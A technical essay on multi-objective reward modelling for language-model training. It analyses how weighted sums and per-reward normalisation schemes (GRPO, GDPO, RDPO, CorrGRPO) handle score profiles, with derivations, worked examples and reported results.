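Suppose the heads work, so that the scores for reasoning, conclusion and coverage are accurate and each responds only to its own quality. The usual next step is to take their weighted sum. The argument that this undoes the separation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer fixes the weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ before training.
2. The reward for an answer is $R=\sum_k w_k r_k$.
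3. The training algorithm receives $R$ and no other information about the answer's quality.
4. Therefore two answers to the same prompt with the same $R$ get the same treatment, however much their score profiles differ.

A single head that put out $R$ directly would train the policy in exactly the same way. For linear heads on a shared backbone, we can even write that head down. If head $k$ computes $v_k\cdot h+b_k$, then

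$$R=\Big(\sum_k w_k v_k\Big)\cdot h+\sum_k w_k b_k,$$

which has the same form as an ordinary one-score reward model. The separate heads may still have been worth training, because labels for each dimension can improve the backbone, as they seem to have done in Pragma-VL. But the policy learns from one number.

### During training and at the optimum

Let $J_k(\theta)$ be the average score on dimension $k$ of a policy with parameters $\theta$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

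$$J=\sum_k w_k J_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla J=\sum_k w_k\nabla J_k.$$

The same holds for the estimate that training computes from $G$ sampled answers:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i} R_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)=\sum_k w_k\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i} r_{k,i}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\Big].$$

Computing a gradient for each head and adding them up gives the same update as computing one gradient from the total. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because it is added once, outside the sum. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change it either, because the mean total is the weighted sum of the mean scores. Dividing by the standard deviation separately for each head would break the equality, and clipping separately for each head could too, but standard GRPO applies both to the total.

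The end point of training, the exact solution $\pi^*$ given earlier, has the same property. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that $\pi^*$ is the optimum by solving its formula for $R$ and substituting the result into the objective. With $Z(x)$ for the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

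The policy $\pi$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. *EXACT* (2026) gets the same result with Lagrange multipliers. The uniqueness of the solution matters here. Without the KL penalty, training could divide probability among tied answers in any way it liked. With the penalty, the odds between any two answers have to be

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\prod_k \exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,[r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)]}{\beta}\right).$$

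Each head multiplies the odds between two responses by its own factor, and these factors cancel out when the responses have equal total scores. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same exponential form for a single improvement step, with the current policy in place of the reference policy.

### Three answers with the same total

Suppose someone asks whether a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the policy writes three answers. All weights are 1.

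| Answer | Reasoning | Conclusion | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Answer A's argument from fuel and maintenance costs to the right recommendation is tight, but it leaves out charging, winter range and the depot. A reader could check every step and would then ask about the omissions. Answer B touches on nearly everything, but its argument has gaps and its conclusion is vague, though roughly correct. It would make a decent first draft. Answer C lists every consideration and recommends the right thing, but the list hardly supports the recommendation. A reader who didn't already know the answer would have little reason to believe it, but might be persuaded by the thoroughness.

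If GRPO samples these three answers as a group, they provide no training signal. A is about 0.37 above the group's average for reasoning, 0.07 above for conclusion and 0.43 below for coverage, so the differences cancel when added, and the same happens for B and C. The optimal policy keeps the original model's ratios between the three answers, so if the original model wrote C six times as often as A, the trained policy does too.

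In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove this for GRPO, which they used to train image-captioning models with scores for correctness, coverage and language. For any fixed set of competing answers, all score profiles with the same total get the same advantage. They present this as a weakness of GRPO, but this part of their result follows from adding the scores alone, so leaving out the normalisation would not separate A from C.

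When three scores between 0 and 1 are added with equal weights, a total of $T$ guarantees only that no score is below $T-2$. A total of 2.1 therefore rules out only scores below 0.1. To be sure that every score is at least 0.7, a developer would need a total of at least 2.7.

### When the sum is the right objective

A good reply to all this is that A, B and C *should* tie if the scores are accurate and the weights express the right trade-offs. Equal weights mean that a point of coverage is worth the same as a point of reasoning. For someone who holds that view, the three answers are equally good and it doesn't matter which one the policy writes. On that view, the sum loses no information that matters. A reader who thinks A is better than C disagrees with the weights, and the remedy is to change them.

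Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that when every weight is positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal. This means that no other policy does better on one dimension without doing worse on another.

The reply is part of an older dispute. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Sutton put this more bluntly after a talk in 2015, saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its abilities. They wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they regarded multi-objective methods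 as solutions to special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote that sentence and dispute it. They object that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and can't express strict priorities. They add that an agent that sees only the total can't adapt quickly when priorities change, and that when something goes wrong, the total can't be used to work out why. They also reject the claim about special cases, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

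The objection about strict priorities is weaker when answers are graded in whole marks. If reasoning must always come before coverage and scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight is large enough. But if a judge gives whole marks from 0 to 4, weights of 5 for reasoning and 1 for coverage are enough, because one extra mark for reasoning outweighs all four for coverage. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) partly applies this approach to language models that search for information. The reward is the answer's overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding evidence. A fully right answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, but the bonus can reverse the order of partly right answers, since 0.5 with the full bonus beats 0.7 without it. The researchers checked for such reversals by testing several bonus sizes on 3,840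 saved runs before choosing one.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the hypothesis holds. The goal must rank every pair of prospects, including gambles, and the ranking must contain no cycles. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change their order (independence). For any three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these four conditions hold if and only if the expected value of some utility function gives the same ranking. The result needs a fifth condition if each reward may depend only on the latest step, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no such reward can express certain goals. That limit doesn't affect a reward model that reads the whole answer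 before scoring it.

Bowling and colleagues show that some reasonable-sounding goals fail the conditions, such as maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose we want the most coverage with an average reasoning score of at least 0.5. A policy that averages 0.5 for reasoning and 0.5 for coverage is then better than one that averages 0.4 and 0.9, because the second breaks the limit. If we mix each policy half and half with a third that averages 0.9 and 0.2, both mixtures satisfy the limit, but their coverage is 0.35 and 0.55. The second mixture is better, which reverses the order and violates independence. One can reasonably take this as an objection to either the reward hypothesis or the goal.

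The theorem, though, provides some function of the score profile, which needn't be a weighted sum. Multiplying the three scores also gives one number, and it ranks B first (0.315), then A (0.243), then C (0.18). Taking the lowest score gives the same order. A developer who prefers B for its balance has a coherent single objective, but adding the scores with equal weights doesn't capture it. So Sutton could be right that one number is enough even if the weighted sum isn't the right number.

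### Weights that nobody knows

The reply depends on the weights being right. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses a public transport system to show two ways this can fail. If the system has to balance delays against pollution and the price of pollution credits changes daily, the weights are unknown during planning. If a new railway line would spoil a beautiful view, people may never be able to put a number on the loss. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing between actual alternatives is much easier than weighing hypothetical ones. Someone who can't say how many points of coverage a point of reasoning is worth may still choose easily between A and C.

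Small errors in the weights matter, and few developers could justify their weights to within 10 percent. Raising the weight on reasoning from 1 to 1.1 gives A a score of 2.19 and C a score of 2.12. With $\beta=0.1$, that doubles the odds of A relative to C. Raising the weight on coverage by the same amount doubles the odds of C relative to A instead.

In practice, engineers train a policy, look at its behaviour and adjust the weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this semi-blind. The process covers only the weightings that someone tried, and it leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that the people affected should decide. The paper gives the example of engaging a clutch quickly and smoothly. The first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. A later study compared several ways of combining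 the two aims and found better policies.

Weights are also a clumsy control, because doubling a weight doesn't double the result. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B learned to solve mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With GRPO and fixed weights, the results were as follows:

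| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% | 701 | 0.962 |
| 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 83.2% | 687 | 0.935 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

Halving the weight on accuracy made no visible difference to accuracy, though each figure is an average over the best trade-offs from a run, which may hide some of the effect. Imprecise weights do little harm if the aims hardly conflict, as seems to be the case here. Reasoning and coverage may conflict more, especially in short answers.

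In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favour using several objectives but list calibration among the unsolved problems. Someone has to set the relative scales of the objectives, or one will dominate the others.

### Heads with unequal errors

The reply also depended on the scores being accurate. The probing experiments showed that reward models are rarely equally accurate on every dimension. Adding scores of unequal accuracy has a drawback that better weights can only partly remove.

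Let each head report $s_k=r_k+e_k$, the true quality plus an error, with everything independent and normally distributed. The total is $R=\sum_k w_k s_k$. Among answers whose total is $t$ above average, the expected gain in true quality and the expected error are

$$t\,\frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Var}(r_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Var}(e_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

Suppose a reward model has two heads, for reasoning and coverage, each with a weight of 1, and both true qualities have a variance of 1. The errors have a variance of 1 for reasoning and 0.25 for coverage, so the total has a variance of 3.25. On average, an answer that scores 3.25 points above the mean is 1 point better in both reasoning and coverage, but its reasoning score is 2 points higher and its coverage score is 1.25 points higher. Someone reading the scores would conclude that reasoning had improved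 more, although half of its gain was error.

The standard correction multiplies each weight by the head's reliability, the share of its score variance that reflects true differences in quality. That makes the weights 0.5 for reasoning and 0.8 for coverage. If we select answers from equally far up the distribution as before, the expected true total rises by about 3 percent, while the gain in reasoning falls by about a fifth. Weights chosen for the true qualities therefore need correcting when they are applied to the scores, and the correction reduces the influence of whichever dimension is hardest to measure. For most questions without an answer key, that is likely to be reasoning or the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that errors stay the same size during training, which the experiments of Gao and colleagues give good reason to doubt.

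### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

Even accurate scores and carefully chosen weights can fail to favour a good compromise. Take three possible answers, scored only for reasoning and coverage: D (0.9, 0.2), E (0.5, 0.5) and F (0.2, 0.9). None of them beats another on both dimensions. With weight $w$ on reasoning and $1-w$ on coverage, the totals are

$$D:\ 0.2+0.7w,\qquad E:\ 0.5,\qquad F:\ 0.9-0.7w.$$

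At $w=0.5$, D and F both score 0.55, and at any other weight one of them scores more, so E never has the highest score. On a plot of the three answers, E lies below and to the left of the line joining D and F, so a straight line moving in from the upper right always touches D or F before E.

Lu and colleagues conclude that fixed weights provably miss such parts of the trade-off curve, and Vamplew and colleagues make the same point. Qiu and colleagues show that whether this happens depends on whether policies may be random. A language model is a random policy, so it can write D half the time and F the other half. It then averages 0.55 on both dimensions, which is better than E. If a policy can assign any probabilities to its responses, the set of achievable averages has no dents, and every Pareto-optimal average is the best for some set of positive weights. A real network can't represent every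 policy, so some dents may remain. Lu and colleagues also argue that scores depend on a network's parameters in a non-convex way. This could make training harder, but it doesn't prove that the curve has dents.

However, each reader sees one answer, not the average of many. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who travels the same route every day and may want to balance cost and comfort over a month or on each trip. D leaves out most of the relevant points, and F's argument barely holds together. If every answer has to be balanced, E is the best of the three, but no fixed weights will give it the highest reward. With equal weights and equal starting odds, its share of the answers falls from 33 to 23 percent at $\beta=0.1$ and to 0.3 percent at $\beta=0.01$.

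Fixed weights give poor control even over averages. At equal weights, every mixture of D and F gets the same total, and a slight change in the weights gives either D alone or F alone the highest total. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies each score's shortfall from the best achievable value by a weight and minimises the largest result. The best achievable score is 0.9 on both dimensions. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.7 for D and F and 0.4 for E, so E wins if we apply the rule to single answers. Qiu and colleagues apply it to a policy's averages, where the even mixture of D and F wins with a shortfall of 0.35. A nonlinear rule therefore protects individual answers only if we apply it to their scores before averaging.

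Such rules can also be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores several nonlinear combinations for PPO that could in principle reach the dents. It reports that one attempted fix made the training signal too noisy for clipping to control. Thresholds and gates are simpler alternatives.

Lu and colleagues instead adjust the reward during training. One of their methods multiplies the total by a factor that grows when the latest checkpoint extends the trade-off curve. With the first weighting in the table above, they report that accuracy rose from 83.2 to 85.0 percent and length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. But the factor is the same for every answer in a training step, so it can't change the relative weights. If their GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as the original does, the factor cancels out and the improvement must be chance.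 Their second method does change the weights, and its trade-offs were better than those of all three fixed weightings. This result is more convincing, although three weightings are too few to show that no fixed weights would have done as well.

### Uses for separate scores when training adds them

A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues asked whether multi-objective reinforcement learning is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, since any rule for combining scores yields one number. The commenter then named two advantages that a single number can't provide: people can inspect the separate scores, and they can change the rule for combining them while the system is in use.

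Inspecting the separate scores helps to locate a fault. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single value, the robot can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. Separate values might show that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then decide whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight. The same distinction applies if a policy starts to write answers like C. The weights are at fault if the reasoning head gives those answers 0.2, but the head itself needs fixing if it gives them 0.9.

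Changing the weights takes little compute unless the policy has to be retrained. With best-of-n sampling, a developer can add up the stored scores again with new weights and pick a different answer. A trained policy has to be retrained for new weights, unless it has learned to handle many weightings. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained such a policy by writing the weights into the prompt. At each step, they drew weights at random, sampled two answers, scored both on every objective, and trained the policy to prefer the answer with the higher weighted total. They tested it at 11 weightings of helpfulness against harmlessness, and at 11 weightings of summary quality against factual accuracy. The policy responded smoothly to the weights, and its trade-offs were better than those of nearly all the competing methods.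 The exception was a variant of Rewarded Soups, which reached higher scores on each single objective but made worse compromises between them.

A reward model can also set the weights based on the prompt, without the user asking, as ArmoRM does. A request for a proof might get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for reasoning, conclusion and coverage. Answers with the profiles of A, B and C would then score 0.84, 0.60 and 0.49. A request for a survey might get the reverse, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for scores of 0.54, 0.80 and 0.89. This handles cases where the right trade-off differs between questions. For any one prompt, though, the reward is still a weighted sum, so other profiles will tie. On the proof, an answer with full marks for reasoning and conclusion and none for coverage gets 0.9, as does one with 0.9 on everything.

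## How normalising scores within a group merges different profiles

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it can give identical advantages to two groups with quite different score profiles. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA described this in January 2026. Their remedy, GDPO, is now the usual alternative to normalising the total.

### Six combinations, two sets of advantages

The paper's smallest example has two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights and two answers per prompt. Each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. The table gives the advantages for each pair, calculated with the sample standard deviation.

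| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO, before batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO produces only two sets of advantages. Liu and colleagues object that an answer that passes both tests while its rival fails both should get a stronger push than one that passes only one test. GDPO gives it a stronger push, but so does GRPO without the division, the variant used for DeepSeek-V3.2. In this example the last two columns differ only by a constant factor of 1.41, so any benefit of GDPO over that simpler fix must come from larger groups. Liu and colleagues counted the distinct sets of advantages as they added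 answers or rewards, and GDPO produced far more than either version of GRPO. The count is weak evidence, since adding random noise to the rewards would also raise it.

### How GDPO works

GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group. For answer $i$ and dimension $k$, with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the group's mean and standard deviation on that dimension,

$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

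It then adds the results, with any weights applied at this point:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{k,i}.$$

If a developer multiplies a reward by its weight before normalising it, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

The last step rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}.$$

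This keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of the training runs failed to converge. All answers in the batch share the same divisor, so a prompt whose answers differ in two respects can still have larger advantages than a prompt whose answers differ in only one.

### Results on tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. Tool calling had one reward for correct calls (from −3 to 3) and one for correct format (0 or 1). Mathematics had one reward for a correct answer and one for a length of at most 4,000 tokens. Code had one reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn. Some code runs added a third reward for programs that ran without errors. The code figures below are averages over four test sets.

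| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
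| | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Answers over the limit | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Code with two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Code with three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| | Programs with errors | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| | Answers over the limit | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The tool-calling figures are the most reliable because they are averages over five training runs. In mathematics, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, each time by less than a percentage point. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is therefore true of length but not quite true of accuracy. The length limit reduced accuracy on AIME, where the three models scored 29.8, 55.4 and 63.7 percent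 before training. GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO but didn't improve on those scores.

The simpler fix, GRPO without the division, failed on tool calling. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.3 percent accuracy, but none of its answers had the correct format. Dropping the division rescales correctness and format equally within a group, so it leaves the balance between them unchanged, but it does change the balance between prompts. When all four sampled answers get the same correctness score, only the format differs, and the division scales that difference up to the same spread as in any other group. Without the division, such prompts contribute little compared with those on which correctness differs by several points. This may be why the model never learned the format.

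### The most variable score dominates

With continuous scores, exact ties between totals are rare, so counting sets of advantages says little. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, give an account that fits this case better. They rewrite GRPO's advantage as

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k (r_{k,i}-\mu_k)}{\sigma_R}=\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,z_{k,i},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the totals and $z_{k,i}$ is the score on dimension $k$ in standard deviations from the group's mean. Each dimension's influence is therefore proportional to its spread within the group. In simulations with four scores and groups of eight answers, one score dominated once its spread was about three times that of the others. The formula agrees. If the four scores are uncorrelated and have spreads of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the total's spread is $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.46$, so the most variable score gets a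 coefficient of 0.87 and the others get 0.29 each.

The spread of scores can easily differ this much between reward-model heads, for instance when labellers agree more about coverage than about reasoning. It also depends on the prompt. If every sampled answer argues equally well but some leave out half the material, coverage determines the advantages for that prompt, whatever its weight.

Pan and colleagues trained a model to lay out slides, with rewards for the correct aspect ratio, little empty space, no overlapping elements and visual balance. Adding GDPO's normalisation raised the share of slides with the correct aspect ratio from 75 to 85 percent and reduced overlaps, while empty space and balance got slightly worse. People's average score for the slides was 3.31 before training, 3.44 after training without GDPO's normalisation, and 3.56 with it.

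Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a larger imbalance when they trained models on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured how many of the sampled answers agreed, from 0 to 1, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own words, on a much wider scale. When they added the rewards before normalising, confidence dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy suffered. Normalising the rewards separately corrected the imbalance, but the policy still degenerated around step 240 unless they penalised the tokens that were making its output less varied. Even when balanced, neither reward measures whether an answer is right.

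The biggest effect comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained their image-captioning model once with separate normalisation and once with normalisation of the total:

| Measure | Untrained model | Total normalised | Scores normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness (DCScore) | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Usefulness for answering questions (CaptionQA) | 70.0 | 67.0 | 75.0 |
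| Comparisons with other models (CapArena) | −34.0 | −71.8 | −12.0 |
| Average length | 131 | 96 | 203 |

Normalising the total left the model worse than it was without training. Its captions also became short, and the policy may have been avoiding mistakes by leaving things out. Ye and colleagues suggest this explanation for another run with short captions.

### Each answer still gets one number

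These results support separate normalisation as a training method, but they don't show that it preserves the score profile. Within a group, GDPO's advantage before batch scaling can be written as

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}=\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,r_{k,i}-c,$$

where $c=\sum_k w_k\mu_k/\sigma_k$ is the same for every answer in the group. This is a weighted sum with weights $w_k/\sigma_k$ in place of $w_k$. The batch step doesn't alter the comparison between answers, since it subtracts the same number from each and divides by the same number. Any two answers in the group with the same value of $\sum_k (w_k/\sigma_k)\,r_k$ get the same advantage, just as answers with equal totals do under GRPO.

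Ye and colleagues also prove that if one answer's profile changes while its total and the other answers stay the same, that answer's separately normalised advantage generally changes too, because each score is normalised on its own. The proof is sound, but it shows only that profiles with equal totals no longer have to tie. Other profiles now tie instead, and which ones do so varies from prompt to prompt.

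In some groups the separate advantages cancel completely. Suppose one reward is the complement of the other, so that $r_2=1-r_1$ for every answer. The two have the same standard deviation and opposite deviations from their means, so with equal weights

$$A_i=\frac{r_{1,i}-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}-\frac{r_{1,i}-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}=0.$$

An example that Liu and colleagues use to show the benefit of GDPO has exactly this structure. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives no signal. According to the January 2026 text, GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. With the population standard deviation, the numbers are:

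| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, normalised | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Second reward, normalised | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reward gives non-zero advantages, but GDPO then adds them, and the sums are zero. Unequal weights would produce a signal, but they would under GRPO too.

Separate normalisation can remove a distinction that GRPO keeps. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for reasoning and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for coverage. Their totals are 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Normalised separately, the reasoning scores become +1.22, 0 and −1.22 and the coverage scores become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so all three advantages are zero. With only two answers per prompt, both advantages are zero whenever each answer is better on one of two equally weighted dimensions. Normalising two numbers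 keeps only their order, so an answer that is far ahead on reasoning and slightly behind on coverage ties with the other answer.

### The three bus answers again

Answers A, B and C from the example about electric buses all had a total of 2.1, so GRPO gave each an advantage of zero. Separate normalisation does tell them apart (again with the population standard deviation and before batch scaling):

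| Answer | Reasoning | Conclusion | Coverage | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tight argument, large omissions | +1.28 | +0.71 | −1.40 | 0 | +0.58 |
| B: some gaps, vague conclusion | −0.12 | −1.41 | +0.54 | 0 | −0.99 |
| C: complete list, hardly any argument | −1.16 | +0.71 | +0.86 | 0 | +0.41 |

The policy now learns to write more answers like A and C and fewer like B, although nobody decided that B was the worst. The standard deviations are 0.29 for reasoning, 0.09 for conclusion and 0.31 for coverage, so a point of conclusion quality counts about three times as much as a point of either of the others. B ranks last because it scored 0.7 for its conclusion, where A and C scored 0.9. On reasoning and coverage alone, B would come first with +0.42, ahead of A with −0.12 and C with −0.30.

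If the gap is real, magnifying it may be useful, because it is the only difference in conclusion quality that the policy can learn from on this prompt. But if the conclusion head had a typical error of 0.1, that error would be larger than the whole spread of 0.09. When all the conclusions are equally good, the normalised conclusion scores are pure noise, but they affect training as much as real differences in reasoning do.

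The order of two answers can also depend on a third. If C had reached the wrong conclusion and scored 0 for it, the spread in conclusion quality would have been much larger and B's small deficit would have mattered less. A would then get +0.83 and B +0.85, although neither answer had changed. GRPO, by contrast, always ranks two answers in the order of their totals, whatever else is in the group.

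### Methods that take correlation into account

Normalising each reward separately ignores how the rewards relate to each other. If reasoning and conclusion scores always rise together, adding them counts the same improvement twice. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* describes RDPO, which the Chinese company Meituan used to train its language model LongCat-Flash. RDPO changes GDPO's procedure in two places.

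RDPO replaces division by the standard deviation with a method less sensitive to outliers, so one extreme score can no longer account for most of the group's advantage. For each reward, it sorts the group's scores, shrinks large gaps between neighbours with a logarithm, and places the answers between 0 and 1 in proportion to the resulting gaps. It then converts those positions into values from a normal distribution.

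The second change is whitening, which turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones. With $\mathbf A_i$ for the list of an answer's normalised scores and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, estimated over recent training steps, the advantage is

$$A_i=\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf A_i,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones, so the formula adds up the whitened scores. Once again, each answer gets one number. With two rewards, whitening does even less than it seems to. If both normalised scores have a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the formula reduces to

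$$A_i=\frac{A_{1,i}+A_{2,i}}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}.$$

With two rewards, the whitened sum is the plain sum divided by a constant, so answers that tied before whitening still tie. Whitening then changes only how strongly the policy learns from one task compared with another. Three of the four tasks in Meituan's training had two rewards, such as one for correct code and one for length. General writing had three (length, a reward model's score and a rubric), so whitening can shift the weights between them.

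On a smaller model, RDPO scored 83.6 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 78.6 for GDPO and 76.5 for GRPO. It also beat GDPO on five of the other six tests. The exception was creative writing, where RDPO scored 21.5, below GDPO's 24.0 and the model's 30.1 before training. On LongCat-Flash, RDPO was compared only with GRPO. The creative writing score rose from 82.5 to 89.0 and the hard prompts score from 65.8 to 76.1, while reasoning and coding results were mixed. Without a GDPO run at that scale, the gains could come from separate normalisation, the treatment of outliers or whitening.

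Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the centred total alone and change only what GRPO divides it by:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k (r_{k,i}-\mu_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ in the group, and each reward's correlation with itself counts as 1. Three uncorrelated rewards give a divisor of $\sqrt3$, and three perfectly correlated rewards give 3, so the policy takes smaller steps when the rewards are positively correlated. Hu and colleagues show that the result is GRPO's advantage multiplied by a positive factor that is the same for every response in a group. Responses with equal totals therefore still get the same advantage, and the most variable score still dominates the comparison within a group. In the example where coverage fell as reasoning rose, the correlation is −1, so the divisor would be zero without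 the small constant $\varepsilon$.

CorrGRPO nevertheless did better than GDPO in the coding experiments, which combined seven rewards. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four tests.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
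| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO and GRPO performed almost equally at three of the four sizes. The weights, which ranged from 0.05 for correct format to 0.60 for passing every test, may explain this. Hu and colleagues write the weights as part of the rewards. If their GDPO runs normalised those weighted rewards, the weights cancelled out and format counted as much as correctness.

CorrGRPO doesn't change the relative advantages within a group, so its gains, if they are real, come from the size of each prompt's update. The NVIDIA example with two answers is also about size, since the argument there is that an answer should get a larger update when it wins on both tests. Better training results from normalisation are therefore poor evidence that the policy has received more of the score profile.

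### When decoupling helps and when it hurts

Decoupling helps most when scores differ in spread for reasons unrelated to their importance. In the experiment by Joarder and colleagues, for example, the scales of confidence and answer agreement came from the formulas used to compute them. Without some correction, the choice of units would have determined what the policy learned.

But a score may also vary more because it is more important. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, which gives a pass-or-fail correctness reward a standard deviation of 0.5. Add four uncorrelated scores for style, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under GRPO, correctness accounts for 0.25 of a total variance of 0.29, or 86 percent. Under decoupled normalisation with equal weights, it accounts for 20 percent, and its share shrinks with every score the developer adds.

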